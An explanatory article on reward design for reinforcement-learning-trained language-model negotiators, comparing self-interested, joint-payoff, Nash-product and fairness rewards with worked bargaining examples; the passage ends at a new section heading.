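# Cooperative and self-interested rewards in training language-model negotiators

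## Bargaining games and how language models are trained to play them

A language model can negotiate on someone's behalf by reading a description of what that person wants, exchanging messages and offers with the other side, and accepting or refusing a deal. Researchers improve such negotiators with reinforcement learning, which gives the result of a model's actions a numerical score (the reward) and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The obvious reward is the negotiator's own payoff, meaning what it, or the person it represents, gets from the deal. But a trainer can also reward it for what the other side gets. Does a negotiator trained that way find better deals, or does it only give more away?

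A negotiator can raise the joint payoff, which is the sum of the two sides' payoffs, by finding a deal that leaves both sides better off, or sometimes by being generous and accepting a worse result for itself. Training could teach a model to do either. What it can learn depends first on the game it plays, because in one of the two kinds of game that researchers use, no deal leaves both sides better off than another.

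### Price bargaining and multi-issue bargaining

The simpler kind is haggling over a price. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, set up a standard version. A buyer and a seller discuss one item. The buyer has a private limit b, the most it will pay, and the seller has a private limit s, the least it will accept. If they agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. Add the two and the price drops out:

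(b − p) + (p − s) = b − s

Say the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would take as little as $60. At a price of $70, the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10. At $90, the buyer gains $10 and the seller $30. The joint payoff is $40 at any price they agree on.

The joint payoff still matters here, because the talks can fail, and then the $40 is lost. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, who train a buyer on products from a dataset of Amazon prices, build their study around this "negotiator's dilemma": a buyer that holds out for a low price claims more of the gain but may lose the sale. So a softer negotiator might raise the joint payoff by rescuing deals that a tougher one would have wrecked. What it cannot do is make any given deal worth more. (And if the seller's limit lies above the buyer's, no price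 suits both, and the right result is a walk-away, a negotiation that ends without a deal.)

Bargaining over several issues is different because the two sides may value the issues differently. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses. In one, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonus, start date, location and job assignment. Each extra dollar of salary for the candidate is a dollar lost to the firm. But if the location matters a great deal to the candidate and little to the firm, the firm can offer the candidate's preferred location in return for a lower salary, and both are better off.

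Differences in belief, like differences in preference, can make a deal better for both sides. In another *PieArena* case, an inventor licenses an invention that needs regulatory approval, and the firm is more doubtful about approval than the inventor is. Suppose, for illustration, that the inventor thinks approval is 60% likely and the firm thinks it is 10% likely. A $1 million bonus, due only on approval, is then worth an expected $600,000 to the inventor, while the firm expects it to cost $100,000. Both will prefer some contract with a bonus and a smaller upfront payment to one with an upfront payment alone.

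Many of the newer training games mix the two kinds of issue. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) uses contracts with 7 to 10 terms. The seller and buyer want opposite things on 3 to 5 of these terms. On the others, each side's preferred option is drawn independently, which leaves room for trades. The games in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) include Craigslist haggling, a job interview with several contract terms, and CaSiNo, in which players divide camping supplies. A player does well in CaSiNo by keeping the supplies it needs most and conceding on the rest.

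### Deal or No Deal

This research often uses a multi-issue game called Deal or No Deal, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and have to divide it. Each player has private point values for the three types of object, and the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player. Every type is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the two players can never both score 10.

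The players exchange messages in ordinary English until one of them signals that they have agreed. Each then separately enters the division it believes they agreed on. If the entries are compatible, each player scores the value of the objects it receives. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if the players give up, which the original rules allow after ten turns. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017) formalizes the game by giving each player a value function over the possible agreements, which the other player can infer only from the conversation. A player therefore has to find out what its partner wants before it can propose a good trade, and the partner may have reasons not to be frank.

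In a made-up scenario, the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 1 point to Ana, each hat 3 and each ball 1. The book is worth 5 points to Ben, and each hat or ball is worth 1. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them.

| Division | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has the book, one hat and one ball; Ben has the rest | 5 | 3 | 8 |
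| From there, Ana gives Ben the book for nothing | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Or Ana trades the book for Ben's hat | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Ana makes that trade and also gets Ben's two balls | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Ana gets everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Ana trades her book for Ben's hat, each gives up 1 point; she gets 3 back and he gets 5. This is logrolling, conceding what one values less in return for what one values more. It is also value creation, because the joint payoff is 14, higher than the 8 from another available deal. If Ana then persuades Ben to give her his two balls, she gains 2 points and he loses 2. This is value claiming, because she takes a larger share of a joint payoff that stays at 14.

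A concession is a move that lowers one's own payoff and raises the partner's. Ana makes one when she hands over the book and asks for nothing. She loses 1 point and Ben gains 5, which raises the joint payoff from 8 to 12 but leaves Ana with 3 points fewer than the trade would have. Other concessions lower the joint payoff. If Ana made the trade and then gave one hat back, she would lose 3 points and Ben would gain only 1.

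A side's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. Ana's and Ben's are zero, so any division that gives each of them something is better for both than no deal. A job candidate with a rival offer, however, should refuse anything worse than that offer. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues subtract each side's outside option from its payoff before adding the two. When the outside options are zero, as in Deal or No Deal, the result is the joint payoff.

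A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The 7–7 trade is Pareto-efficient, and so is the division in which Ana gets everything, because Ben cannot gain a point unless she loses one. That division has a joint payoff of only 10, so Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard than the highest joint payoff. The difference is not limited to this example. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) report in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that the Pareto-efficient outcomes of Deal or No Deal average 6.6 points per player, while the best attainable average is 7.5. In any single game the two players can score at most 19 together, 10 for one and 9 for the other.

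If failed negotiations count as zero, a model's average score can rise because it closes more deals, takes a larger share of their value, or finds better trades that increase their total value. A higher average alone therefore doesn't show that the model has found better trades.

### Playing, scoring, updating

In each round of training, the model receives a scenario that includes its private values or price limit, then negotiates with a partner. A program scores the deal, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters before the next dialogue begins. The algorithm trains the model only on its own words and uses the partner's words as context.

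Scoring a negotiation can be difficult because "$40" in free conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore have their models make offers through separate commands, Liu and colleagues require a tagged action with every message, and Tabacof and Joglekar keep a running ledger of the proposed terms. When payoffs are not numerical, a judge can provide the score, as in *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), where another language model rates each final agreement from 0 to 5. Trainers usually give a failed negotiation a score of zero, but Tabacof and Joglekar deduct 0.3 points on a scale where the worst possible contract scores 0, so their seller never does better by walking away.

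Each dialogue is scored only at the end, so a good opening and a bad last message in the same dialogue receive the same score. The algorithm needs many dialogues to tell good messages from bad ones.

Many projects start with plain imitation, which teaches a model to write sensible offers before anyone rewards it for good ones. Lewis and colleagues used 5,808 dialogues between people; Bergemann and colleagues used dialogues that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, held with itself. Liao and colleagues turn imitation into a way of learning from rewards. Their model plays 500 games against a copy of itself, which yields 1,000 transcripts, one from each player's side of each game. They compute the average score, keep the transcripts that scored above it, train the model to imitate those, and repeat for up to ten rounds. This simple method gives a transcript just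 above the average as much weight as an excellent one, makes no use of the poor ones, and favors players whose scenarios happened to allow high scores.

Policy-gradient methods learn from poor dialogues too. Lewis and colleagues use the oldest of them, REINFORCE. Take the score r of a finished dialogue and subtract μ, the running average of past scores. If the difference is positive, the update makes the words that the model wrote more likely; if it is negative, less likely. In their version the word at position t in a dialogue of length T gets the weight

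γ^(T − t) × (r − μ), with γ = 0.95,

so that words near the end, closer to the deal, count for more. After every four such updates they add one round of imitation on the human dialogues, to keep the model's English from drifting. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the training in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* uses after an imitation stage, is a later method of the same family that restrains how far each update can move the model.

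Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in the other 2026 training studies named here, changes the point of comparison. A score of 5 may be a triumph in one scenario and a poor result in the next, so a single running average is a bad yardstick. GRPO instead has the model play the same scenario several times, eight times in the study by Bergemann and colleagues, and judges each dialogue against its own group:

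advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The advantage determines the direction and strength of the update. If four dialogues from one scenario earn 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, the mean is 5 and the advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. If all four earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

In price bargaining, every deal reached in a given scenario has the same joint payoff. If the joint payoff were the only reward, GRPO could therefore distinguish deals from failed negotiations, but not good prices from bad ones.

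### Who sits on the other side

In self-play, the model negotiates with a copy of itself. Liao and colleagues use the same parameters for both negotiators and change only the instructions and private values, so the partner improves along with the model. The average of the two copies' payoffs is exactly half their joint payoff, so whatever one copy gains at the other's expense cancels out. A rising average can reflect more agreements or better deals, but it doesn't measure how well the model claims value for itself.

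A frozen partner does not change during training. Lewis and colleagues used a model that had only learned to imitate people. They call this self-play too, although only one of the two models was learning. Bergemann and colleagues use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and keep it fixed for three reasons. A fixed partner makes it easier to work out which moves earned a reward, two models that adapt to each other can settle into degenerate habits, and GPT-4.1 bargains well enough to be worth learning from. Liu and colleagues also have the software intercept any move that breaks the seller's own cost limit, so that the buyer cannot profit from the seller's mistakes.

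A model trained against a fixed partner may learn little beyond that partner's habits. Tabacof and Joglekar train against two frozen buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and still caution that competence against a fixed set of opponents is not equilibrium behaviour, the way play would settle if both sides kept adapting.

Joint training updates both negotiators at once. "Joint" describes which models learn, not how they are rewarded. A buyer and a seller can train together while each is rewarded only for its own payoff, and a trainer can reward a negotiator for the joint payoff while its partner stays fixed. Lewis and colleagues decided against joint training because the models' messages drifted away from human language.

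## How own and joint payoff are combined in one reward

Whether the partner is a copy, a frozen model or a second learner, the trainer has to turn two payoffs into one number before the algorithm can use them. Write x for the negotiator's own payoff and y for the partner's. The simplest mixture is

R = x + λy

where λ, the mixing weight, sets how much a point for the partner counts next to a point for oneself. Liao and colleagues define their Deal or No Deal rewards this way for any λ from −1 to 1, and run self-play at −1, 0 and 1. At 0 the negotiator is self-interested, and at 1 its reward is the joint payoff. At −1 the reward is the difference between the two payoffs, so a point for the partner hurts as much as a point lost.

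When λ is positive, giving up one point raises the reward if the partner gains more than 1/λ points as a result. At λ = 0.5, the partner has to gain more than two points.

### The same mixture in other notations

Game theorists often blend own payoff with the total instead of with the partner's payoff. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives the total a share α and own payoff the remaining 1 − α, and Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, start from the same blend. Multiplied out for two players, it is the additive form again:

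(1 − α)x + α(x + y) = x + αy

So α is simply λ. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, leave own payoff whole and add a fraction w of the total on top:

x + w(x + y) = (1 + w)x + wy = (1 + w) × [x + (w ÷ (1 + w)) × y]

The factor 1 + w in front multiplies every reward, so it cannot change which of two deals scores higher. Dropping it leaves the additive form with λ = w ÷ (1 + w). If a trainer adds a joint-payoff term of weight 1, own payoff counts twice, because it is also part of the joint payoff. The reward is then 2x + y and λ is 0.5, so the other side's payoff counts half as much as own payoff. A weight of 9 gives λ = 0.9, and no finite w gives λ = 1, where the two payoffs would count equally.

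The prisoner's dilemma can be used to check the conversion. In the two-player version, each player can give up c to give the other a larger benefit b. Apt and Schäfer calculate that the smallest w at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone, is c ÷ (b − c). The conversion turns this into λ = c ÷ b, which matches the price rule that cooperating is worthwhile once λ times the partner's benefit covers one's own loss.

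Apt and Schäfer list two more blends from earlier work, one that uses the average payoff instead of the total and one that weighs a player's own payoff against the other players' payoffs. The same weight means different things across the five blends.

| Reward for two players | Equivalent λ | λ at a stated weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x + λy | λ | 0.5 |
| (1 − α)x + α(x + y) | α | 0.5 |
| x + w(x + y) | w ÷ (1 + w) | 0.33 |
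| (1 − β)x + β(x + y) ÷ 2 | β ÷ (2 − β) | 0.33 |
| (1 − δ)x + δy | δ ÷ (1 − δ) | 1 |

"Half the weight on the group" can mean anything from a third to a fully joint reward, so anyone comparing two experiments has to convert their weights to a common scale first.

### One game at several weights

For example, a Deal or No Deal pool might contain three books, one hat and two balls. Player A values each book at 2 points, each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. Player B values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, and only the balls are wanted by both. The table gives A's reward for four divisions.

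| Division | A's and B's payoffs | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes everything | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A leaves B the hat | 10, 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 |
| A leaves the hat and one ball | 8, 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| A leaves the hat and both balls | 6, 10 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 26 |

At λ = 0, A gets the same reward whether it takes everything or leaves B a hat that is worth nothing to A and 6 points to B. Any positive λ, even 0.01, makes leaving the hat better for A, while a negative λ makes keeping it better. This comparison covers only completed deals. If B would rather walk away than accept nothing, even a self-interested A has a reason to leave the hat.

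For any λ between 0 and 1, A's best deal is to leave the hat and keep the balls. Handing over a ball lowers A's reward by 1 point at λ = 0.5 and by 0.2 points at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, A's reward is the same whoever gets the balls, because the joint payoff is 16 either way. Above 1, A does best by giving both balls away. All of the gain in joint payoff in this game comes from the hat, and any positive λ rewards A for leaving it.

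### What group normalisation removes

Under GRPO, only the ratio between the two weights matters. Replacing x + 0.5y with 2x + y doubles every reward, but it also doubles the group's mean and standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. *Learning to Negotiate* gives this as a reason for using GRPO on negotiations: the training signal reflects how good a dialogue is relative to others from the same scenario, regardless of the absolute scale of the scores. In plain REINFORCE, doubling the rewards doubles the size of every update, much as a higher learning rate would.

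The scale still has some effect, because the reward usually includes more than the payoffs. Tabacof and Joglekar also subtract small penalties for messages that the program cannot parse and for prolonging the negotiation, and they give a failed negotiation a fixed score. Doubling the payoff part of such a reward without changing the rest halves the weight of the penalties relative to the payoffs.

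Normalisation can give even a tiny λ a large effect. If A takes everything in two of four dialogues and leaves the hat in the other two, all four rewards are 10 at λ = 0 and the model learns nothing. At λ = 0.01 the rewards are 10, 10, 10.06 and 10.06, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, exactly as they would be at λ = 1. But if A's own payoff also varies within the group, the 0.06 difference has almost no effect on the advantages.

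In price bargaining, normalisation leads somewhere less obvious. A seller with limit s who sells at price p to a buyer with limit b has the reward

(p − s) + λ(b − p) = (1 − λ)p + λb − s

Within one scenario, b and s are fixed, so the joint term is the same for every sale. If every dialogue in the group ends in a sale, normalisation removes both this constant and the factor 1 − λ, and a seller at λ = 0.5 gets the same training signal as a self-interested one. The weight makes a difference only when some dialogues fail. Suppose the limits are $60 and $100, as before, and a group contains one failed negotiation and sales at $70, $80 and $90. At λ = 0 the rewards are 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the $70 sale has an advantage of about −0.45, so training makes it less likely. At λ = 0.5 the rewards are 0, 25, 30 and 35, and the $70 sale has an advantage of about +0.19, so training makes it more likely.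 As long as λ is below 1, the joint term trains the seller more strongly to avoid failure, but a sale at a higher price still earns a higher reward.

All this assumes that the trainer adds the payoffs before normalising, as ordinary GRPO does. *GDPO* (2026) introduces a newer method for training with several rewards, which normalises each reward within the group before adding them. It is meant to distinguish dialogues that have the same total reward but different own and joint payoffs. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, shows that ordinary GRPO gives such cases identical updates, while separate normalisation generally does not. According to *Decomposer* (2026), on music, the reward that varies most can dominate under ordinary GRPO, whatever the stated weights.

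A joint-payoff reward, however, is meant to treat equal totals alike. In a group with one dialogue for each of the four divisions above and λ = 1, ordinary GRPO gives the three divisions worth 16 the same advantage. Separate normalisation gives them about +0.91, +0.23 and −0.44 before the final rescaling, with the lowest going to the division where A hands over both balls. B's payoffs vary more than A's in this group, so dividing each player's payoffs by their own spread reduces B's weight and makes the effective λ 0.44. The effective λ would be different in another group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes separate normalisation as an implicit way of weighting the rewards, which seems right. These hidden weights are a drawback for a trainer who wants to report a λ.

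### Angles, labels and units

Psychologists describe how much people care about others' outcomes with an angle, which they call social value orientation. Researchers have turned it into a reward:

R = cos(φ) × x + sin(φ) × y

Dividing this reward by cos(φ) gives the additive form with λ = tan(φ). *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses the angular form for a car that meets a pedestrian, with 0° for a purely self-interested car and 90° for one that considers only the pedestrian's interests. An angle of 45° corresponds to λ = 1. λ rises faster at larger angles. Going from 0° to about 27° raises it by 0.5, while going from 45° to about 63° raises it by 1.

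*Role Play* (2024) calls an angle of 0° "individualistic", 45° "prosocial" and 90° "altruistic". These names make it easy to forget that the effect of a weight depends on the payoffs it multiplies.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, use a planner for the camping game CaSiNo rather than a negotiator trained by reinforcement learning. The planner lists every possible division of the supplies, scores each one as own points plus λ times the partner's expected points, and picks the one with the highest score. They tested it on 150 recorded dialogues whose participants the dataset classes as "proself" or "prosocial". When the planner stood in for a proself or prosocial person, they set λ to 1 or 2 respectively, and then tried 0.2 and 0.6.

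With λ = 2, the planner gave everything away and scored zero in every prosocial group, where people had averaged between 16 and 19 points. With λ = 0.2 and 0.6, it kept nearly everything and averaged 35.2 points out of a possible 36, while people averaged 18.1.

The game's point values explain both results. Each package of food, water or firewood is worth 3, 4 or 5 points to a player, and giving one away raises the score when λ times the partner's value exceeds one's own. In the least favourable case, the player gives up 5 points so that the partner gets 3, which raises the score only when λ is above 5/3, or about 1.67. At λ = 2, therefore, the planner gives every package to the partner, regardless of who needs it more. In the most favourable case, the player gives up 3 points and the partner gets 5, which raises the score only when λ is above 0.6. At λ = 0.2 the planner has no reason to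 give anything away, and at 0.6 even the most favourable exchange leaves the score unchanged. Of the four weights, only λ = 1 falls inside the range where the planner trades. In the proself dialogues with the most room for trades, it chose divisions worth 41.75 points in total at that weight, 21.21 of them its own, compared with 39.22 and 20.00 for people, but no live partner had to agree to its divisions. That weight was labelled "proself", although λ = 1 is the fully joint reward and would count as prosocial in *Role Play*.

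Cui and Lin conclude that an additive λ is an exchange rate that converts the partner's points into one's own, and that researchers have to test the label and the size of the weight separately. To test the label, they swapped the weights between proself and prosocial participants. This barely affected how well the planner predicted whether people would accept an offer. The prediction score was 0.768 with both matched and mismatched labels at the smaller weights, and 0.911 against 0.904 at the larger ones, a difference well within chance. Changing the size of the weights, however, had moved the planner from keeping nearly everything to keeping nothing. A study that only compared a "prosocial" negotiator at λ = 2 with a "proself" one at λ = 1 would have wrongly attributed the large effect of the weight's size to personality.

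The total doesn't always show how the points are split between the two sides. With the smaller weights, the planner's divisions were worth 36.51 points on average and people's deals 36.49, but the splits were very different.

Mismatched units can also change the effective weight on the partner's payoff in training. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, divide the points by 5 in Deal or No Deal and by 18 in CaSiNo. This is harmless because they train on own payoff alone (λ = 0). If a trainer later added the partner's raw Deal or No Deal points to this reward, the effective weight would be five times the stated one. Tabacof and Joglekar put each side's utility on a scale from 0, its worst contract, to 1, its best. Adding two such scores is reasonable, but the sum no longer measures total dollars. If the contract terms can move one side's result by $10,000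 and the other's by $100,000, then λ = 1 treats $1,000 for the first as equal to $10,000 for the second.

### The Nash product

One way round the choice of units is to multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. The Nash product is each side's gain over its outside option, multiplied together:

(x − own outside option) × (y − partner's outside option)

Multiplying B's points by ten also multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking of deals doesn't change. The ranking by sum can change. In the books-and-hat game, the three good divisions all have a joint payoff of 16. With B's points multiplied by ten, their sums become 70, 88 and 106, and the highest sum goes to the division in which A gives both balls away. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) recount in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* that John Nash proved maximising this product is the only rule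 that satisfies four conditions: the chosen deal is Pareto-efficient, two sides in identical positions get equal treatment, the units don't matter, and removing deals that the rule would not have chosen makes no difference.

Unlike the joint payoff, the product also depends on how the payoff is divided. With outside options of zero, the three divisions that tie at 16 have products of 60, 64 and 60, so the 8–8 division scores highest. In the $60-to-$100 sale, the product is 300 at $70, 400 at $80 and 300 at $90. A negotiator trained on the product therefore has a reason to aim for the middle price, whereas the joint payoff is the same at all three. Xu and colleagues favour this kind of objective because maximising a plain total can require extreme sacrifices. In their example, a healthy person gives a kidney to a stranger. The total rises because the stranger lives, but most people would not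 call it fair to require the donation.

Xu and colleagues build the mixture with logarithms:

R = log x + α log y

At α = 1, this reward ranks deals as the Nash product does when the outside options are zero, and at α = 0 it ranks them by own payoff. In between, α weights percentage changes in payoff, whereas λ weights changes in points. A would give B the first ball when α is above about 0.78, since doing so lowers A's payoff by 20%, from 10 to 8, and raises B's by about 33%, from 6 to 8.

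Using the product of the two sides' gains as a training reward has drawbacks. If a deal leaves one side with no gain, the product is zero, the same as for no deal, and its logarithm is undefined; Xu and colleagues assume that all payoffs are positive. If both sides end up below their outside options, the product of the two negative gains is positive, and a program that doesn't check for this will reward a deal that both should have refused. Singh and colleagues apply the product to Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, but they use it to steer a model that generates pairs of payoffs without any negotiation.

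### The fairness reward

Chawla and colleagues take a different formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who devised it to describe people who dislike unequal results. In Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, it becomes the reward for a Deal or No Deal negotiator:

R = x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

The coefficient a sets the penalty for being behind the partner, and b sets the penalty for being ahead. When both are 0, the reward is the negotiator's own payoff. Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 for their "fair" negotiator, so its reward is its own payoff minus three quarters of the difference between the two payoffs, regardless of who is ahead.

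Unlike a reward for the joint payoff, the fairness reward can rank a deal lower even when it is better for both sides. A deal that gives each side 5 points has no gap and scores 5. A deal that gives the negotiator 7 and the partner 10 scores 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, although both sides do better and the joint payoff is 17 instead of 10. A negotiator that maximises this reward will turn down a deal that creates more value if too much of the new value goes to the partner.

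When the negotiator is behind, the reward can be rewritten as 1.75x − 0.75y, where x is its own payoff and y is its partner's. This is equivalent to the additive form with λ = −0.43, so each extra point for the partner lowers the reward. When the negotiator is ahead, the reward is 0.25x + 0.75y, or λ = 3, so giving up a point raises the reward even if the partner gains only half a point. The mixing weight therefore drops abruptly from 3 to −0.43 when the partner overtakes the negotiator. In the books-and-hat game, the 8–8 division has the highest reward, 8, and leaving the partner only the hat gives 7. Leaving the hat and both balls, for payoffs of 6 and 10, gives a reward of 3. This is less than the reward of 4 for a wasteful division in which A takes two books and the hat and each side gets 4.

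*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) takes a somewhat similar approach, treating social value orientation as a target angle. It computes the angle that the two sides' rewards actually form and penalises an agent for deviating from its target. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) distinguishes this penalty from the weighted-sum version, which is also called social value orientation and also uses an angle. The penalty depends only on the ratio of the payoffs, so payoffs of 2 and 2 meet a 45° target just as well as 8 and 8. Only the own-payoff term in the reward distinguishes these two outcomes.

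A taste for equality doesn't have to lead to turning down better deals. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use

R = (αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

in games where agents share a common resource. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls the smaller payoff counts for more, and in the limit nothing else counts. For positive payoffs and an α strictly between 0 and 1, the reward rises whenever both payoffs rise, so 7 and 10 always beat 5 and 5.

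### What the trainer has to know about the partner

None of these rewards requires the negotiator to have access to the partner's private values. The scoring program needs them at the end of the dialogue. In a simulated game, the program assigns these values itself, but outside a simulation they may be hard to get. Jiang and colleagues design their method to learn from logs of conversations with real users. Calculating an own-payoff reward from such a log requires only the agent's own result, while a mixed reward would also require the deal's value to the user.

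At λ = 0, the program needs no information about the partner's values. For any other λ, it needs the partner's payoff from each deal, in units comparable with the negotiator's own. It needs the partner's outside option only to score a failed negotiation, because subtracting that option's value from every outcome in a scenario changes nothing after group normalisation. For the Nash product, the units don't matter, but the program needs the partner's outside option to score every deal. The fairness reward compares the two payoffs directly, so they need the same scale and the same zero point. If B's points are recorded at ten times their size, an equal 8–8 division becomes 8–80 and scores −46.

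When the partner's values are unknown, a program can use an estimate, as Cui and Lin's planner does by averaging over the six possible orders of the partner's priorities. An average is enough for the additive reward, because the expected reward depends only on the partner's expected payoff. It is not enough for the fairness reward. If the negotiator gets 6 points and the partner is equally likely to get 2 or 10, the expected payoffs match, so the deal looks perfectly fair and scores 6. But the actual gap is 4 points in either case, and the score should be 3.

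## When a joint-payoff term produces concessions instead of better trades

A positive λ favours any change in behaviour that gives the partner a large enough gain. A negotiator can produce such a gain in four ways. It can reach a deal when one side would otherwise walk away, or take a smaller share of the same deal. It can be truthful about its own priorities and find out the partner's, so that both sides know which trades are worth proposing. Or it can find a better trade, as Ana does when she swaps her book for Ben's hat.

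These routes often occur together, and each can raise the average joint payoff. But which one the model learned matters a lot to the person it negotiates for. A better trade can leave that person better off, while accepting a smaller share of the same deal leaves them worse off unless the deal would otherwise have failed.

### A self-interested negotiator already wants an efficient deal

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) use as their benchmark a strategic negotiator that knows both sides' values and the least its partner will accept, and maximises its own payoff. This negotiator picks a Pareto-efficient deal even without a joint-payoff term in its reward.

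To see why, suppose the negotiator picked an inefficient deal. Then some other deal would be better for one side and no worse for the other, so the partner would accept it too. If that deal gave the negotiator more, the negotiator would have picked it. So the negotiator can pick an inefficient deal only when there is a tie, where another deal would give the partner more and the negotiator the same. A positive λ breaks such ties in the partner's favour, as with the hat in the books-and-hat game.

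Suppose Ben refuses anything worth less than 3 points to him. Ana could satisfy him with three balls, which are worth 3 points in total to her, or with the book, which is worth 1. To maximize her own payoff, she gives him the book and keeps everything else, so she gets 9 points and he gets 5. Her selfish choice also produces the highest joint payoff this pool allows, 14 points.

Selfishness doesn't always lead to the highest joint payoff, though. If Ben would accept zero points, a selfish Ana keeps everything, including the book, because he has nothing to trade for it. If they could also exchange money, Ben could pay her the equivalent of 3 points for the book and both would gain. A well-informed selfish negotiator therefore also reaches the highest joint payoff when the terms include money. Without money, a joint-payoff term can still raise the total by making gifts worthwhile.

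Apart from such gifts, a joint term can create value only by changing what the two sides know or whether they agree. Real negotiators don't know each other's values, and a selfish one may have reason to hide its own. Ana might pretend to love the book so that Ben will give her more for it. If he concludes that the book is out of reach, the trade never happens. At λ = 1 she has nothing to gain from the bluff, because her reward no longer depends on how the points are divided. This is probably the best argument for a joint term. But the term makes only Ana more candid. If Ben is self-interested, he still has the same reasons to mislead her.

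### Forty points to divide

The agreement route is easier to calculate, and the result is less encouraging. Suppose there are 40 points to divide and the negotiator makes one offer. It offers the partner s points and keeps 40 − s. The partner accepts with probability s/40, so a more generous offer is more likely to succeed, and both sides get zero if the partner refuses. The expected reward is

(s ÷ 40) × [(40 − s) + λs]

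Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best offer:

s = 20 ÷ (1 − λ), up to a maximum of 40

| λ | Offer to partner | Chance of a deal | Own expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff | Expected joint payoff | Joint payoff per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 26.7 | 67% | 8.9 | 17.8 | 26.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

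The expected joint payoff doubles entirely because of deals that would otherwise have failed. Every completed deal is still worth 40 points, so neither side has found a better trade. The negotiator secures the extra deals by giving away its share, and at λ = 0.5 it gives away everything, even though the reward still counts its own points twice as heavily as the partner's. It does this because a concession makes the deal more likely to go through, and in the reward the partner's gain offsets half of what the negotiator gives away.

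Whether these concessions are a failure depends on whom the negotiator works for. If one company owns both sides, the extra agreements are worth having and it hardly matters how the payoff is divided. A client who has a stake in only one side would have done better with the selfish negotiator, even though it failed to reach agreement half the time.

Now suppose that the two sides could also make a trade that raises the total from 40 points to 50. A negotiator that finds the trade and still offers the partner 20 points keeps 30 for itself. The partner accepts half the time, as before, so at λ = 0.5 the expected reward is ½ × (30 + 0.5 × 20) = 20. A negotiator that misses the trade and hands over all 40 points also has an expected reward of 20. The training signal is the same on average, but the negotiator's own expected payoff is 15 in one case and 0 in the other. (The highest reward goes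 to a negotiator that does both. It finds the trade, gives the partner 40 of the 50 points, and earns 30.)

### Why learning may find the concession first

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. Softer offers are easy to produce because they require no knowledge of the partner's values, and they work in almost every scenario. Even a slightly softer offer earns a slightly higher expected reward when the partner is hard to please.

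To logroll, the model has to find out what the partner wants, work out which of its own items are worth little to it, and ask for the right thing in return. The right items also change from one scenario to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that an untrained model gets each of the three steps right one time in ten. The whole trade then appears in one dialogue out of a thousand, and fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight dialogues contain an example. GRPO can't reinforce a trade that appears in none of a group's dialogues.

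Half a trade can also be a concession. If Ana gives away the book without getting the hat in return, her reward falls from 5 to 4 at λ = 0 but rises from 6.5 to 8 at λ = 0.5. Swapping the book for the hat gives her the highest reward in both cases, 7 at λ = 0 and 10.5 at λ = 0.5.

On these numbers, the joint term might lead a learner towards the full trade, because the mixed reward rises at each step, whereas the selfish reward falls when Ana gives up the book and rises only once she has the hat. But the second step depends on Ben, who has no reason to give up the hat in return once he has the book. Training can then settle on the gift, because it scores better than where Ana began and getting from there to the swap takes Ben's generosity. A learner that makes its concessions conditional ("the book, if I get the hat") avoids this, but it has to produce the condition before the algorithm can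 reinforce it.

### Cooperative motives in people

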